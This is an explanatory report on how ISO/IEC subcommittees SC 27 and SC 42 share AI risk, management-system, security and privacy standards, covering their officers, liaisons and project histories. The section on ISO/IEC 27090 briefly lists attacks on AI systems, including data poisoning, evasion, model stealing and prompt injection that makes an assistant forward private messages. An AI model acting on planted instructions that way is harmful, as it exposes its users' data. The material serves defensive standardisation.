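# How ISO/IEC subcommittees SC 27 and SC 42 divide AI security and privacy standards

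## The two committees, who leads them and what links them

SC 27 and SC 42 are committees that write international standards for information technology. SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and SC 42 covers artificial intelligence. The security and privacy of AI systems fall under both subjects, and each committee has taken part of the work. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on securing AI systems, and is finishing ISO/IEC 27091, guidance on protecting privacy in them.

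The public record of how this came about is incomplete because both committees keep their working documents behind a login. Some resolutions and annual plans are public, either on the parent committee's website or on that of the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS).

### ISO, IEC and the stages of a draft

ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, DIN in Germany, BSI in the United Kingdom and NSAI in Ireland. Both organisations cover information technology, so they run one joint technical committee for it, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 24 subcommittees, more than 4,500 experts, 47 participating members (P-members), which vote and send experts, and 58 observers (O-members), which follow the work.

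A subcommittee's working groups, each led by a convenor, draft its standards. A project editor is responsible for the text of each standard. One national body provides the subcommittee's secretariat and the committee manager who runs it.

A standard normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | ISO code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item (PWI) | 00 | Experts study a topic; no project exists yet |
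| New work item proposal (NP) | 10 | Members vote on whether to start a project |
| Working draft (WD) | 20 | The working group writes and revises the text |
| Committee draft (CD) | 30 | National bodies comment on the text |
| Draft international standard (DIS) | 40 | National bodies vote and comment on a complete draft |
| Final draft (FDIS) | 50 | National bodies take a last yes-or-no vote |
| Publication | 60 | ISO and IEC issue the standard |

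Lighter documents, called technical specifications and technical reports, have their own draft ballots (DTS and DTR) in place of the DIS.

The committee picks a track of 18, 24 or 36 months when it starts a project. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) gives a typical long schedule for the revision of ISO/IEC 27004: first working draft in December 2024, committee draft a year later, DIS in December 2026 and publication in December 2027. Such dates slip easily, and at the same meeting SC 27 gave six other projects nine more months each.

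### How a project lands in a committee

Most projects start in the committee where someone proposes them, as nobody assigns incoming topics. A small SC 42 project shows the usual route. In April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee registered a preliminary work item on de-identifying training data for machine learning. It assigned the item to WG 2, its working group on data, with Srinivas Poosarla of India as editor. Six months later, WG 2 recommended turning it into a technical specification, and SC 42 asked its committee manager to open a twelve-week ballot. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the United States objected and Brazil abstained.

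The proposal form for that ballot already assigned the project to WG 2, so national bodies voted on the topic, the editor and the working group together. A member who thought the work belonged elsewhere could object, but the ballot did not offer a choice between committees. A project can also go to a different working group from the one that recommended it. At the October 2024 meeting, WG 4 recommended a standard on the quality of generative AI output, and the form assigned it to WG 2.

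De-identification is a privacy technique, and Poosarla was also co-editing privacy projects in SC 27 at the time. The resolutions give no reason why this project went to SC 42.

A project can later move to another committee. In October 2024 SC 27 approved the transfer of ISO/IEC 10267, which covers a measure of how much personal information a dataset contains, from the data management subcommittee SC 32 to SC 27's WG 5. SC 42 also received a transfer when it was starting out, taking over the big data programme of a JTC 1 working group in May 2018.

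### Two scopes that overlap

According to the JTC 1 page for SC 27 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), the committee dates from 1990, when it took over the security work of an earlier subcommittee. At a plenary in Vladivostok, JTC 1 voted to create SC 42. ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018.

The two committees' official scopes differ in kind. ISO's published scope for SC 27 covers standards for "the protection of information and ICT", including "generic methods, techniques and guidelines to address both security and privacy aspects". Its examples include security management systems and controls, cryptography, identity management, biometrics, privacy and evaluation criteria. The scope lists methods of protection but hardly any technologies to protect, and it does not mention AI.

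ISO defines SC 42's scope as standardization in the area of artificial intelligence. Within that scope, the committee serves as the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's programme on AI and gives guidance to other JTC 1, ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Security and privacy are not in the scope statement.

A standard on attacks against machine-learning models fits both scopes, because it protects ICT and is standardization in the area of AI. Neither scope excludes the other committee's subject or contains a rule for work that falls under both. The wording supports only weaker inferences. The phrase "generic methods" for security points towards SC 27, and the guidance role suggests that SC 42 expected other committees to do some AI work themselves.

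Both committees have worked on topics where AI and security overlap. SC 27 lists AI security among the areas into which it has expanded. SC 42 is developing a technical specification on functional safety and AI (ISO/IEC TS 22440), whose scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. When the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) security study group set up a group on AI security strategy in April 2025, it sent its *LS on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025) to both committees, addressing it to SC 27's WG 4 and WG 5 and to SC 42.

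A third JTC 1 subcommittee also covers privacy. In October 2024 SC 27 asked JTC 1 to reconsider a plan for a new subcommittee on consumer privacy, arguing that the plan would split up expertise and let the new subcommittee decide which existing projects it should receive. The United States and New Zealand voted against that request. ISO now lists JTC 1/SC 44, on consumer protection in the field of privacy by design, in liaison with both SC 27 and SC 42.

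### Current officers

The SC 27 names below come from JTC 1's page of August 2026. The most recent full list for SC 42 is in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which went to JTC 1 that September. The chairs' terms of office come from ISO, and the convenors' terms come from the two committees' resolutions of October 2024.

| Post | Holder | National body | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
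| SC 27 chair | Andreas Wolf | DIN, Germany | until end of 2027 |
| SC 27 committee manager | Sobhi Mahmoud | DIN, Germany | in post August 2026 |
| SC 27/WG 1, information security management systems | Edward Humphreys | BSI, United Kingdom | 2025–2027 |
| SC 27/WG 4, security controls and services | Faud Khan | SCC, Canada | 2025–2027 |
| SC 27/WG 5, identity management and privacy technologies | Kai Rannenberg | DIN, Germany | 2025–2027 |
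| SC 42 chair | Wael William Diab | ANSI, United States | until end of 2027 |
| SC 42 committee manager | Heather Benko | ANSI, United States | in post September 2025 |
| SC 42/WG 1, foundational standards | Marta Janczarski | NSAI, Ireland | 2025–2027 |
| SC 42/WG 2, data | David Boyd | ANSI, United States | in post September 2025 |
| SC 42/WG 3, trustworthiness | David Filip | NSAI, Ireland | 2025–2027 |

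Two of these people were new in their posts in 2025. Khan became acting convenor of WG 4 in October 2024, after Johann Amsenga had led the group for more than twelve years. Janczarski succeeded Paul Cotton of Canada, who had convened SC 42's WG 1 since its start. Her name appears as "Janczarki" in the resolution that appointed her, probably a typing error, since the later officer list has "Janczarski".

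Boyd's entry is the least certain. SC 42 made appointments for WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4 in October 2024 but not for WG 2, probably because WG 2 runs on a different cycle. In April 2023 SC 42 thanked the group's past and interim convenors, which suggests that the post changed hands around then. A three-year term from that point would have ended in 2026.

Both officer lists predate the autumn 2026 meetings, so the table would not show any appointments made there. SC 27 had scheduled a virtual plenary for 7 and 8 October 2026, and SC 42 had planned one in Sydney the same month.

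### What a liaison permits

The formal link between SC 27 and SC 42 is a liaison, which mainly provides access to documents. ISO introduces each committee's liaison list by stating which committees can see whose documents. A committee in liaison can comment on a draft but cannot vote on it.

SC 27 and SC 42 can each read the other's documents, and ISO shows this on both committees' pages. Such access is not always mutual. SC 43, the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, can read SC 27's documents but is not on the list of committees whose documents SC 27 can read.

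The missing vote matters less because the voters in both committees are national bodies, and many of them, including ANSI, DIN and BSI, belong to both. A British AI expert who dislikes an SC 27 draft can try to persuade BSI to vote against it. But liaison does not give SC 42, as a committee, a say in when an SC 27 draft is finished or what it covers.

Each committee can appoint a liaison representative to speak for it in the other. In October 2024, SC 27 appointed Rusne Juozapaitiene of Lithuania as its representative to SC 42, in a resolution that sets no end date. Juozapaitiene and Antonio Kung of France also represent SC 27 in the European cybersecurity committee CEN/CLC JTC 13.

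SC 42 also has a post for a liaison representative to SC 27, but the documents cited here do not name its holder. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a meeting-by-meeting history of SC 42, reports that in April 2019 the committee asked its WG 3 to review an SC 27 study of AI's impact on privacy and to send comments through "the Liaison Representative of SC 42 towards SC 27". SC 42's resolutions of April and October 2024 appoint representatives to other committees, on subjects from user interfaces to machine safety, but none to SC 27. This does not suggest that the post is vacant, because those appointments mostly accompany new liaisons and the one with SC 27 is old.

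SC 42 calls its link with SC 27 an "enhanced liaison" and lists it as ongoing in its 2025 plan, under the subject of security, cybersecurity and privacy protection for AI. An ad hoc group that SC 42 first set up in 2019 has supported the liaison. ISO/IEC JTC 1 presents enhanced liaison as one of its new approaches to cooperation and offers an example but no rules for what "enhanced" adds. Two committees can have an enhanced liaison even if they already work together more closely. SC 42 approved one with ISO/TC 215, the health informatics committee, in April 2024, when the two already shared a working group.

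### Joint working groups with other committees

A joint working group involves closer cooperation than any liaison because experts from two committees write the text together. It usually has a convenor from each committee, and one committee handles the administration. SC 27 and SC 42 both have joint working groups with other committees.

| Committees | Subject | Administrative lead |
|---|---|---|
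| SC 27 and SC 37 (biometrics) | Cybersecurity testing and evaluation of biometrics | SC 27 |
| SC 27 and ISO/TC 307 (blockchain) | Security, privacy and identity for blockchain | ISO/TC 307 |
| SC 42 and SC 7 (software engineering) | Testing of AI-based systems | SC 42 |
| SC 42 and ISO/TC 215 (health informatics) | AI-enabled health informatics | SC 42 in its own plan, ISO/TC 215 on ISO's page |
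| SC 42 and IEC SC 65A (industrial system aspects) | Functional safety and AI systems | SC 42 |
| SC 42 and ISO/TC 37 (language and terminology) | Natural language processing | SC 42 |
| SC 42 and ISO/CASCO (conformity assessment) | Conformity assessment schemes for AI systems | SC 42 |
| SC 42 and ISO/TC 68 (financial services) | AI financial systems | SC 42 |

SC 42 also shared a group on AI governance with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance, and closed it in April 2022 after the group's standard was published. SC 42 now has six active joint groups and five working groups of its own, so it does more of its work in shared groups than a count of its own groups would suggest.

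Neither SC 42's 2025 plan nor the August 2026 page for SC 27 lists a joint group between the two committees. The plan includes SC 27 in the same list of partners as the joint groups, but gives its status as "enhanced liaison". The SC 27 page names two joint groups in its structure and briefly mentions a third, on connected vehicles, but it mentions SC 42 only as a committee with which SC 27 collaborates on AI.

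SC 27's October 2024 agreement with SC 37 shows what the arrangement involves. SC 27 took the administrative lead, appointed Julien Bringer of France as co-convenor until the end of 2027 and invited SC 37 to name a second. It opened the group to P-members of both committees and to outside organisations in liaison with them. It also transferred its standard ISO/IEC 19989-1 to the group and promised a second project if members approved it. A summary by the Indian national body, BIS's *Important points from Working group and plenary meetings of JTC 1/SC 27*, also lists ISO/IEC 19792 as transferred, but the resolution does not.

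A joint group also gives two committees a place to handle disputes over which of them should do the work. In early 2024 SC 7 proposed a standard on testing machine-learning systems. SC 42 thought the proposal overlapped significantly with a document their joint group was already drafting, and preferred that it not go ahead. If it did, SC 42 wanted the joint group to take it on, and offered to support SC 7 as maintainer of the published text. SC 27 and SC 42 have no shared drafting group, so when their work overlaps, one committee has to own the project and the other has to comment from outside.

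Some experts have worked with both committees. In October 2024, Milan Patel of the United Kingdom was SC 27's editor for ISO/IEC 27090. That month, SC 42 re-appointed an editor of the same name and country for an amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, its framework for machine-learning systems. Mahmoud, who manages SC 27, was earlier a secretary of the joint group on AI governance.

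## 2018 to 2023: AI risk and management standards go to SC 42

SC 42 started both of its standards on managing AI. The public record shows no bid from SC 27 for either one and no proposal for a joint project.

### A German proposal on AI risk

At its first meeting, in April 2018, SC 42 set up a study group on trustworthiness under David Filip of Ireland. The group's terms of reference, reproduced in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), covered threats and risks to AI systems and ways of reducing them, and also named security and privacy. SC 42 was therefore studying both subjects from the start, although neither is in its scope statement.

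Germany then proposed a standard on risk assessment. SC 42 discussed the proposal in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018 and agreed to hold a ballot on a new work item, according to the meeting history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The ballot passed on 13 February 2019, and SC 42 gave the project to WG 3, the trustworthiness working group that had just replaced the study group. Peter Deussen of Germany became project editor. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) dates his appointment to 13 February 2018, two months before SC 42 first met, so the year is probably a typo.

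At the Sunnyvale meeting, SC 42 also opened a liaison with ISO/TC 262, which is responsible for the general risk standard ISO 31000. The meeting also addressed an AI governance project that overlapped with the work of SC 40, the IT governance subcommittee. SC 42 supported a joint working group on the project only on the condition that SC 42 ran it. The record contains no similar bargaining with SC 27 over risk, even though SC 27 already had a risk standard, ISO/IEC 27005.

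The draft of ISO/IEC 23894 had passed its committee ballot by September 2020. In April 2022 SC 42 approved a form identifying the text as a "horizontal deliverable", meaning a document for committees in many fields to build on. ISO and IEC published the standard in February 2023, after four years of development, one year more than the longest standard track allows.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds to ISO 31000

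ISO 31000 is a risk management standard that isn't specific to any technology. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and sets out principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation, and a process. In the process, an organisation defines the context and its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks. It consults, monitors and keeps records throughout.

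ISO/IEC 23894 follows the same order. It refers to the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds guidance where AI needs it, so a reader needs both documents. When identifying risks, for example, the organisation considers its own assets, such as data and models, and what individuals and communities could lose, such as privacy or health. When it analyses consequences, it considers effects on people and society as well as on its own business. Annexes list objectives and sources of risk, and relate the risk process to the life cycle of an AI system. Security and privacy are among the objectives, along with fairness, safety and transparency.

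Like ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 27005 builds on ISO 31000, so the two standards have much the same process. They differ mainly in what counts as a harm. ISO/IEC 27005 deals with risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and helps organisations meet the risk requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, SC 27's management system standard. It largely does not cover a bank's model that works as designed but turns down creditworthy applicants from one district, because nobody has breached the bank's security. ISO/IEC 23894 does cover that case. Both standards apply if an intruder alters the model's training data.

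SC 27 was revising ISO/IEC 27005 while SC 42 was writing ISO/IEC 23894. The revision had reached the DIS stage by March 2022, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022). It came out that October, four months before ISO/IEC 23894.

### The management system project

A committee must produce a justification study before writing a management system standard. In Tokyo in October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group to write the study for AI, with Jim MacFie of Canada as convenor. The group's terms of reference, in the 2020 plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1, cite Annex L of JTC 1's supplement to the ISO and IEC rules. The group had to identify the elements of an AI management system standard, show that one was viable, and report by April 2020. Its members represented their countries, an arrangement called "national body mode".

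SC 42 approved the study in April 2020. Under ISO's rules, such studies cover overlap with existing standards, so this one probably contains SC 42's case for a separate AI standard alongside ISO/IEC 27001. However, it is an internal committee paper, and the public records show only that SC 42 approved it.

SC 42 finished approving the project on 26 August 2020, registered it as ISO/IEC 42001 and assigned it to WG 1, the group for foundational standards. Its October 2020 plenary approved only the project plan. The editor was Marta Janczarski, whom SC 42 then listed under Canada. Paul Cotton, who convened WG 1, was also from Canada, so Canada's national body supplied the leaders of the study, the working group and the project. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

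In the March 2022 plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 27's WG 1 warned of an "unnecessary proliferation" of management system standards and gave sector-specific standards as its example. It wanted JTC 1 and SC 27 to endorse only two management system standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. SC 42's AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was already a committee draft by then. Six months before the plan, SC 42 had listed sector-specific extensions of its AI management system as possible future work.

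The warning, read literally, would exclude ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not mention AI, and WG 1 may have been thinking only of rival security standards. It also came a year and a half after SC 42 had approved the project. The warning shows that SC 27's management system experts disliked new standards of this type, but it does not show that they opposed ISO/IEC 42001.

### ISO/IEC 42001 beside ISO/IEC 27001

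ISO requires its management system standards to share a common structure. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 therefore have the same main clauses, numbered 4 to 10, on context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Much of the wording is identical. Both require an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, compare them with a reference list in Annex A, and explain in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and which it leaves out.

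ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls for information security, while ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 on topics such as AI policy, the origin and quality of data, testing, event logs, information for users, and suppliers. None of the 38 is specifically about security or privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 27001 has no equivalent requirement.

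ISO/IEC 42001 addresses security and privacy in its annexes. Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls, mentions threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and refers to ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 on handling incidents. Annex C lists security and privacy among the objectives an organisation may set for its AI. Annex D explains how to combine the AI management system with others, and names ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. SC 42 thus left the detail of both subjects to SC 27's standards. These references are advice, and an organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified to either of the others.

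SC 42 has since built up a set of supporting documents that resembles SC 27's:

| Purpose | SC 27 | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the management system | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Guidance on controls | ISO/IEC 27002 | Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Guidance on risk | ISO/IEC 27005 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Requirements for certification bodies | ISO/IEC 27006-1 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Guidance on auditing | ISO/IEC 27007 | Preliminary work item since April 2024 |

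At its Seoul meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 registered the auditing item, with Yonosuke Harada of Japan as editor, and approved a proposal for a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small and medium-sized firms.

### A firm that already has ISO/IEC 27001

Suppose a company sells recruitment software and holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for it. The software includes a model that ranks job applicants, and customers have started asking for ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

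The company can keep its procedures for controlling documents, training staff, running internal audits and correcting faults, because they already meet clauses that the two standards share. It has to extend them to the ranking model and the people who build it. It also needs an AI policy, and has to check how that policy fits with its existing security and privacy policies.

The risk assessment takes more work. The existing risk register covers the theft of applicants' data and tampering with the servers, but probably not a model that ranks older applicants lower because few of them appear in the training data. The company has to add such risks and then separately assess how the ranking could affect applicants, who are not its customers and may not know the model exists.

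Next, the company compares its controls with the 38 in Annex A and writes a second statement of applicability. Some existing measures will serve both systems. For example, restricting who can change the training data is a security control that also protects the model against poisoning. Others will need additions. Security logs record who logged in but not which version of the model ranked which applicant, so the company has to record that too.

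A certification body can check the clauses that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share in a single audit, but it issues a separate certificate for each standard. Its auditors need to be competent in both information security and AI, because ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets the requirements for certifying information security management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 sets those for certifying AI management systems.

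### Editions and European adoption

The 2023 texts of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are first editions. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023) reports that in October 2023 SC 42 decided to amend its standards on AI terminology and machine-learning systems to cover generative AI. SC 42 opened no such amendment for ISO/IEC 23894. When it re-appointed its project editors a year later, the list had nobody for ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42001, so probably neither was under revision then. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so both are due for review in 2028 unless SC 42 acts sooner.

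In Europe, SC 42 works with JTC 21, the AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets them develop texts together or adopt each other's. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021 and set up an ad hoc group a year later to consider joint projects. CEN and CENELEC adopted the risk standard as EN ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024. SC 42's resolutions from that year mention no European edition of ISO/IEC 42001.

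Adopting a standard in Europe does not make it a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 has drafted separate standards on risk management and quality management for that purpose. The Act addresses the risks that an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas SC 42's two standards start from the objectives of the organisation that uses them.

### The ad hoc group on SC 27

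The Tokyo plenary that launched the management system study also set up a group, AHG 4, to deal with SC 27. SC 42 made Deussen its convenor. He was already editing the risk standard, and in 2020 and 2021 he and Sun Yan of China were SC 42's two liaison officers to SC 27.

AHG 4 only had to give SC 27 feedback on a set of documents from SC 27's WG 5, the working group on identity management and privacy, and on any revised drafts that SC 27 sent within a month of its plenary. Six months earlier, SC 42 had asked its WG 3 to comment on WG 5's study of AI and privacy. AHG 4's terms of reference do not mention management systems or ISO/IEC 27001, which belongs to a different SC 27 working group. The two Tokyo groups therefore appear to have had separate jobs, and there is no evidence that AHG 4 discussed which committee should write the AI management system standard.

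Its output was the feedback itself, which went to SC 27 with a copy to SC 42. The comments are not public. By September 2020 SC 42 had marked the group as completed, and in December 2020 ISO's page for SC 42 listed an ad hoc group for liaison with the cloud computing subcommittee, SC 38, but none for SC 27. Then SC 42 revived it:

| SC 42 plenary | What the records show |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Set up to collaborate with SC 27 |
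| April and October 2020 | No entry |
| April–May 2021 | Re-established to collaborate with SC 27 |
| October 2021 | Re-established to respond to SC 27 |
| April 2022 | Re-established to respond to SC 27 |
| October 2022 | Re-established, as AHG 4, to respond to SC 27 |
| April 2023 | Re-established, as AHG 4, to support the enhanced liaison with SC 27 |
| October 2023 | Absent from the chair's summary |
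| April and October 2024 | Absent from the resolutions |

The change from "collaborate" to "respond" probably does not mean that relations had cooled. Under the 2019 terms of reference, the group's job was already to respond to SC 27's drafts, even though the meeting history called this collaboration. The later wording may just be more accurate. The history does not give the revived group's terms of reference or name its convenor.

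It is unclear whether the group still exists. An ad hoc group ends unless its committee re-establishes it, and the last publicly recorded re-establishment was in April 2023. Diab's October 2023 summary does not mention the group, but he described the summary as a list of examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that the group had ended.

The 2024 resolutions are complete lists of decisions, but the lack of a decision on AHG 4 does not prove that it had ended either. AHG 7, the group on European cooperation, was in the same position. SC 42 re-established it in April 2023, and neither set of 2024 resolutions renews it. Yet in October 2024 SC 42 asked AHG 7 to consider whether it should disband, so it was still active. AHG 4 could also have continued without a renewal.

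At both 2024 plenaries, SC 42 thanked Deussen as one of its convenors, although he led none of the working groups or joint working groups on its November 2024 officer list. He must have convened some other group. It may have been AHG 4, but the evidence is weak because SC 42 had other temporary groups at the time.

### What "enhanced liaison" means

The term "enhanced liaison" first appears in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022), which does not define it. The plan lists an enhanced liaison with SC 27 among SC 42's progress in working with other committees between November 2021 and September 2022. SC 27's plan of March 2022 calls for "close cooperation" with SC 42, since many AI standards have security and privacy components, but mentions neither an enhanced liaison nor a group to support one.

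Later documents do not supply the missing details. The April 2024 resolution on the health informatics committee is a single sentence. At the same meeting, by contrast, SC 42 created a joint advisory group on sustainability with SC 39 and gave it a convenor, a task and a reporting date. ISO's current page for SC 42 does not mark either liaison as enhanced.

The term therefore looks more like a description than a formal status with its own rights. For SC 27, it probably meant an ordinary liaison plus a standing group to prepare SC 42's comments.

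SC 27 disbanded its ad hoc group AHG 2 in October 2024, according to the BIS summary. The group's purpose isn't given in the summary or the resolution, and nothing connects it with SC 42, so there is no evidence that it was AHG 4's counterpart. It was separate from SC 27's AG 2, an advisory group on trustworthiness that contributes to a JTC 1 working group on that subject, and from SC 42's AHG 2, which handled liaison with SC 38.

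If SC 27 had a body for settling overlaps with SC 42, it was more likely AG 5, its strategy advisory group. SC 27 set up AG 5 in July 2020, and its remit includes overlapping scopes and disagreements over who should take a project, "including committees outside SC 27". According to the 2022 plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1, AG 5 drafted replies to outside questionnaires, for instance on smart manufacturing. The plan mentions no case involving AI.

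## AI security: ISO/IEC 27090 in SC 27, 2022 to 2026

SC 27 began work on an AI security standard in WG 4, its working group on security controls and services, where the project was proposed and remained. When that work began, SC 42 had been studying threats to AI systems for almost four years. No public record shows that JTC 1 or either subcommittee decided the subject belonged to SC 27.

### The proposal in WG 4

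WG 4 first registered the topic as preliminary work item 7699. In the July 2022 work programme, ISO/IEC (2022) reasoned that AI systems can fail when attackers exploit weaknesses that come from how developers build them and from their heavy reliance on data. WG 4 planned to describe the threats and the failures they cause, then work out which security measures were necessary.

The topic had become a formal proposal by February 2022. A list of new work items from ISO (2022) includes it as ISO/IEC NP 27090, with a 36-month track and the date 3 May 2022. This is probably the date the vote closed, because another proposal on the list entered its ballot on 11 February and has a date exactly twelve weeks later. The July work programme still shows only the preliminary item, but its WG 4 entries were out of date. For example, it lists the supplier security standard ISO/IEC 27036-1 as a final draft,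 although ISO and IEC had published it in 2021.

The proposal passed. Security Talent's *Contribute to a Security Standard for AI Systems*, a recruitment notice for experts, reproduces a text from the Dutch national body, NEN, that describes ISO/IEC 27090 as a precursor to new or modified security controls, possibly including those in ISO/IEC 27002 and ISO/IEC 42001. The project's supporters therefore hoped that SC 27's work would feed into an SC 42 standard. SC 42 finished ISO/IEC 42001 too early for this, before ISO/IEC 27090 had passed its committee draft vote.

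The public records do not name the country that made the proposal or give the result of the vote. The country that proposes a standard often supplies its editor, as Germany did for the AI risk standard. Milan Patel, the editor in October 2024, was from the United Kingdom, so the proposal may have been British, but this is a guess.

WG 4 was a natural place for ISO/IEC 27090. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022), WG 4 was starting more and more projects on big data and AI, and was working with SC 42 on big data. SC 27 had also set a precedent in 2020 by publishing ISO/IEC 20547-4, the security and privacy part of a big data architecture series whose other parts belong to SC 42.

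SC 42's comments on ISO/IEC 27090, if it made any, are not public. SC 42 renewed its ad hoc group for responding to SC 27 in April 2022, while the vote was probably still open, but the records do not show which drafts the group read. WG 4 often asked interested committees for co-editors. Whether or not it asked SC 42 for one, ISO/IEC 27090 is the only WG 4 project past the preliminary stage with a single editor in the list that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 approved in October 2024. Patel's own work for SC 42 may have partly made up for this.

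### From committee draft to publication

Voting on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to ISO/IEC (2024). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) explains that SC 27 took no decisions on WG 4's projects at its meeting the following month, because the working group had not met beforehand. In October SC 27 set target dates of 15 December 2024 for the DIS and 2 May 2025 for publication, but it missed both.

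The German edition of the DIS is dated April 2025 and was open for public comment until 9 July (ISO/IEC, 2025). The international vote closed on 10 July. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The Serbian standards institute's copy of the project record gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date (ISO/IEC, 2026).

In Germany and the United Kingdom, the national committees for security controls were responsible for the text. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) lists the British adoption under "Security Controls and Services". British or German AI experts who wanted to influence their country's vote would therefore have had to go through the security experts.

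The title and scope changed along the way:

| Version | Subject in the title | Subject in the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Committee draft, 2024 | Security threats and failures | Security threats and failures |
| DIS, April 2025 | Security threats | Security threats and failures |
| Final draft, March 2026 | Security threats and compromises | Security threats and compromises specific to AI systems |
| Published standard, October 2026 | Security threats and compromises | Security threats and compromises specific to AI systems |

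The catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2025) shows that the DIS dropped "failures" from its title but not from its scope. The new wording already appears in the record of the closed DIS vote from ISO/IEC (2025), so it probably came from comments on that draft.

An AI system can fail without being attacked, for example because its training data are old. WG 4 never meant to cover such cases, since its original proposal was about failures caused by attacks, but the word "failures" could include them. "Compromises" excludes them and also describes some attacks better. Someone who copies a model through thousands of queries has compromised it, even though the model has worked correctly throughout.

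The words "specific to" also exclude threats that AI systems share with other systems. A stolen administrator password, for example, can give an intruder access to any system, AI or not, and SC 27's general standards already cover it.

The title changed again between March and June 2026, losing the opening words "Guidance for". The German catalogue entry for the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives the shorter English title, but the German title below it still translates the 2022 wording, including the reference to failures.

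### What the standard covers

*ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on ISO27001security, an independent website about SC 27's standards, lists three main clauses. They cover applying ordinary information security to AI, the types of compromise, and the countermeasures and how these affect one another. Annexes match attacks to stages of the AI life cycle and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and discuss federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

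The standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page, with a description, the possible consequences, and ways of detecting and mitigating the attack. In general terms, the main ones work like this:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example of a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | A fraud detector ignores one group of accounts |
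| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | A malicious email passes a filter |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Someone learns that a person was a hospital's patient |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's responses | A recognisable face leaks |
| Model stealing | Copies the model, by intrusion or by repeated queries | A competitor gets the model without paying to develop it |
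| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in text that a language model processes | An assistant forwards private messages |
| Output injection | Gets a model to produce harmful code or commands | A website runs the code |

SC 27 relied on SC 42 for much of the background in ISO/IEC 27090. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 22989 for AI concepts, ISO/IEC 5338 for the life cycle, ISO/IEC 42001 for management, and ISO/IEC 38507 for governance. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 38507 jointly with SC 40 and the other three on its own.

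Despite its shorter title, ISO/IEC 27090 is still guidance. It sets no requirements, so a company cannot get a certificate for it. But it can be useful in an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets organisations take controls from any source. A company could adopt one of ISO/IEC 27090's measures against poisoning and list it in its statement of applicability, and the auditor would check it along with the company's other controls.

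### One road sign, two committees

Suppose somebody puts a few stickers on a stop sign, and a car's image classifier reads it as a speed limit sign. SC 42's WG 3, the trustworthiness group, treats this as a robustness problem. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change, and the cause of the change is secondary. Snow or faded paint could produce the same mistake.

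WG 3's ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which can prove that a network behaves in a certain way over a whole range of inputs. For example, if ε limits how far each pixel of a photograph *x* may change, a classifier *f* is stable around *x* when *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every altered photograph *x′* within that limit. A proof of stability shows that no alteration within the limit can change the classifier's answer, whether weather or vandalism causes it.

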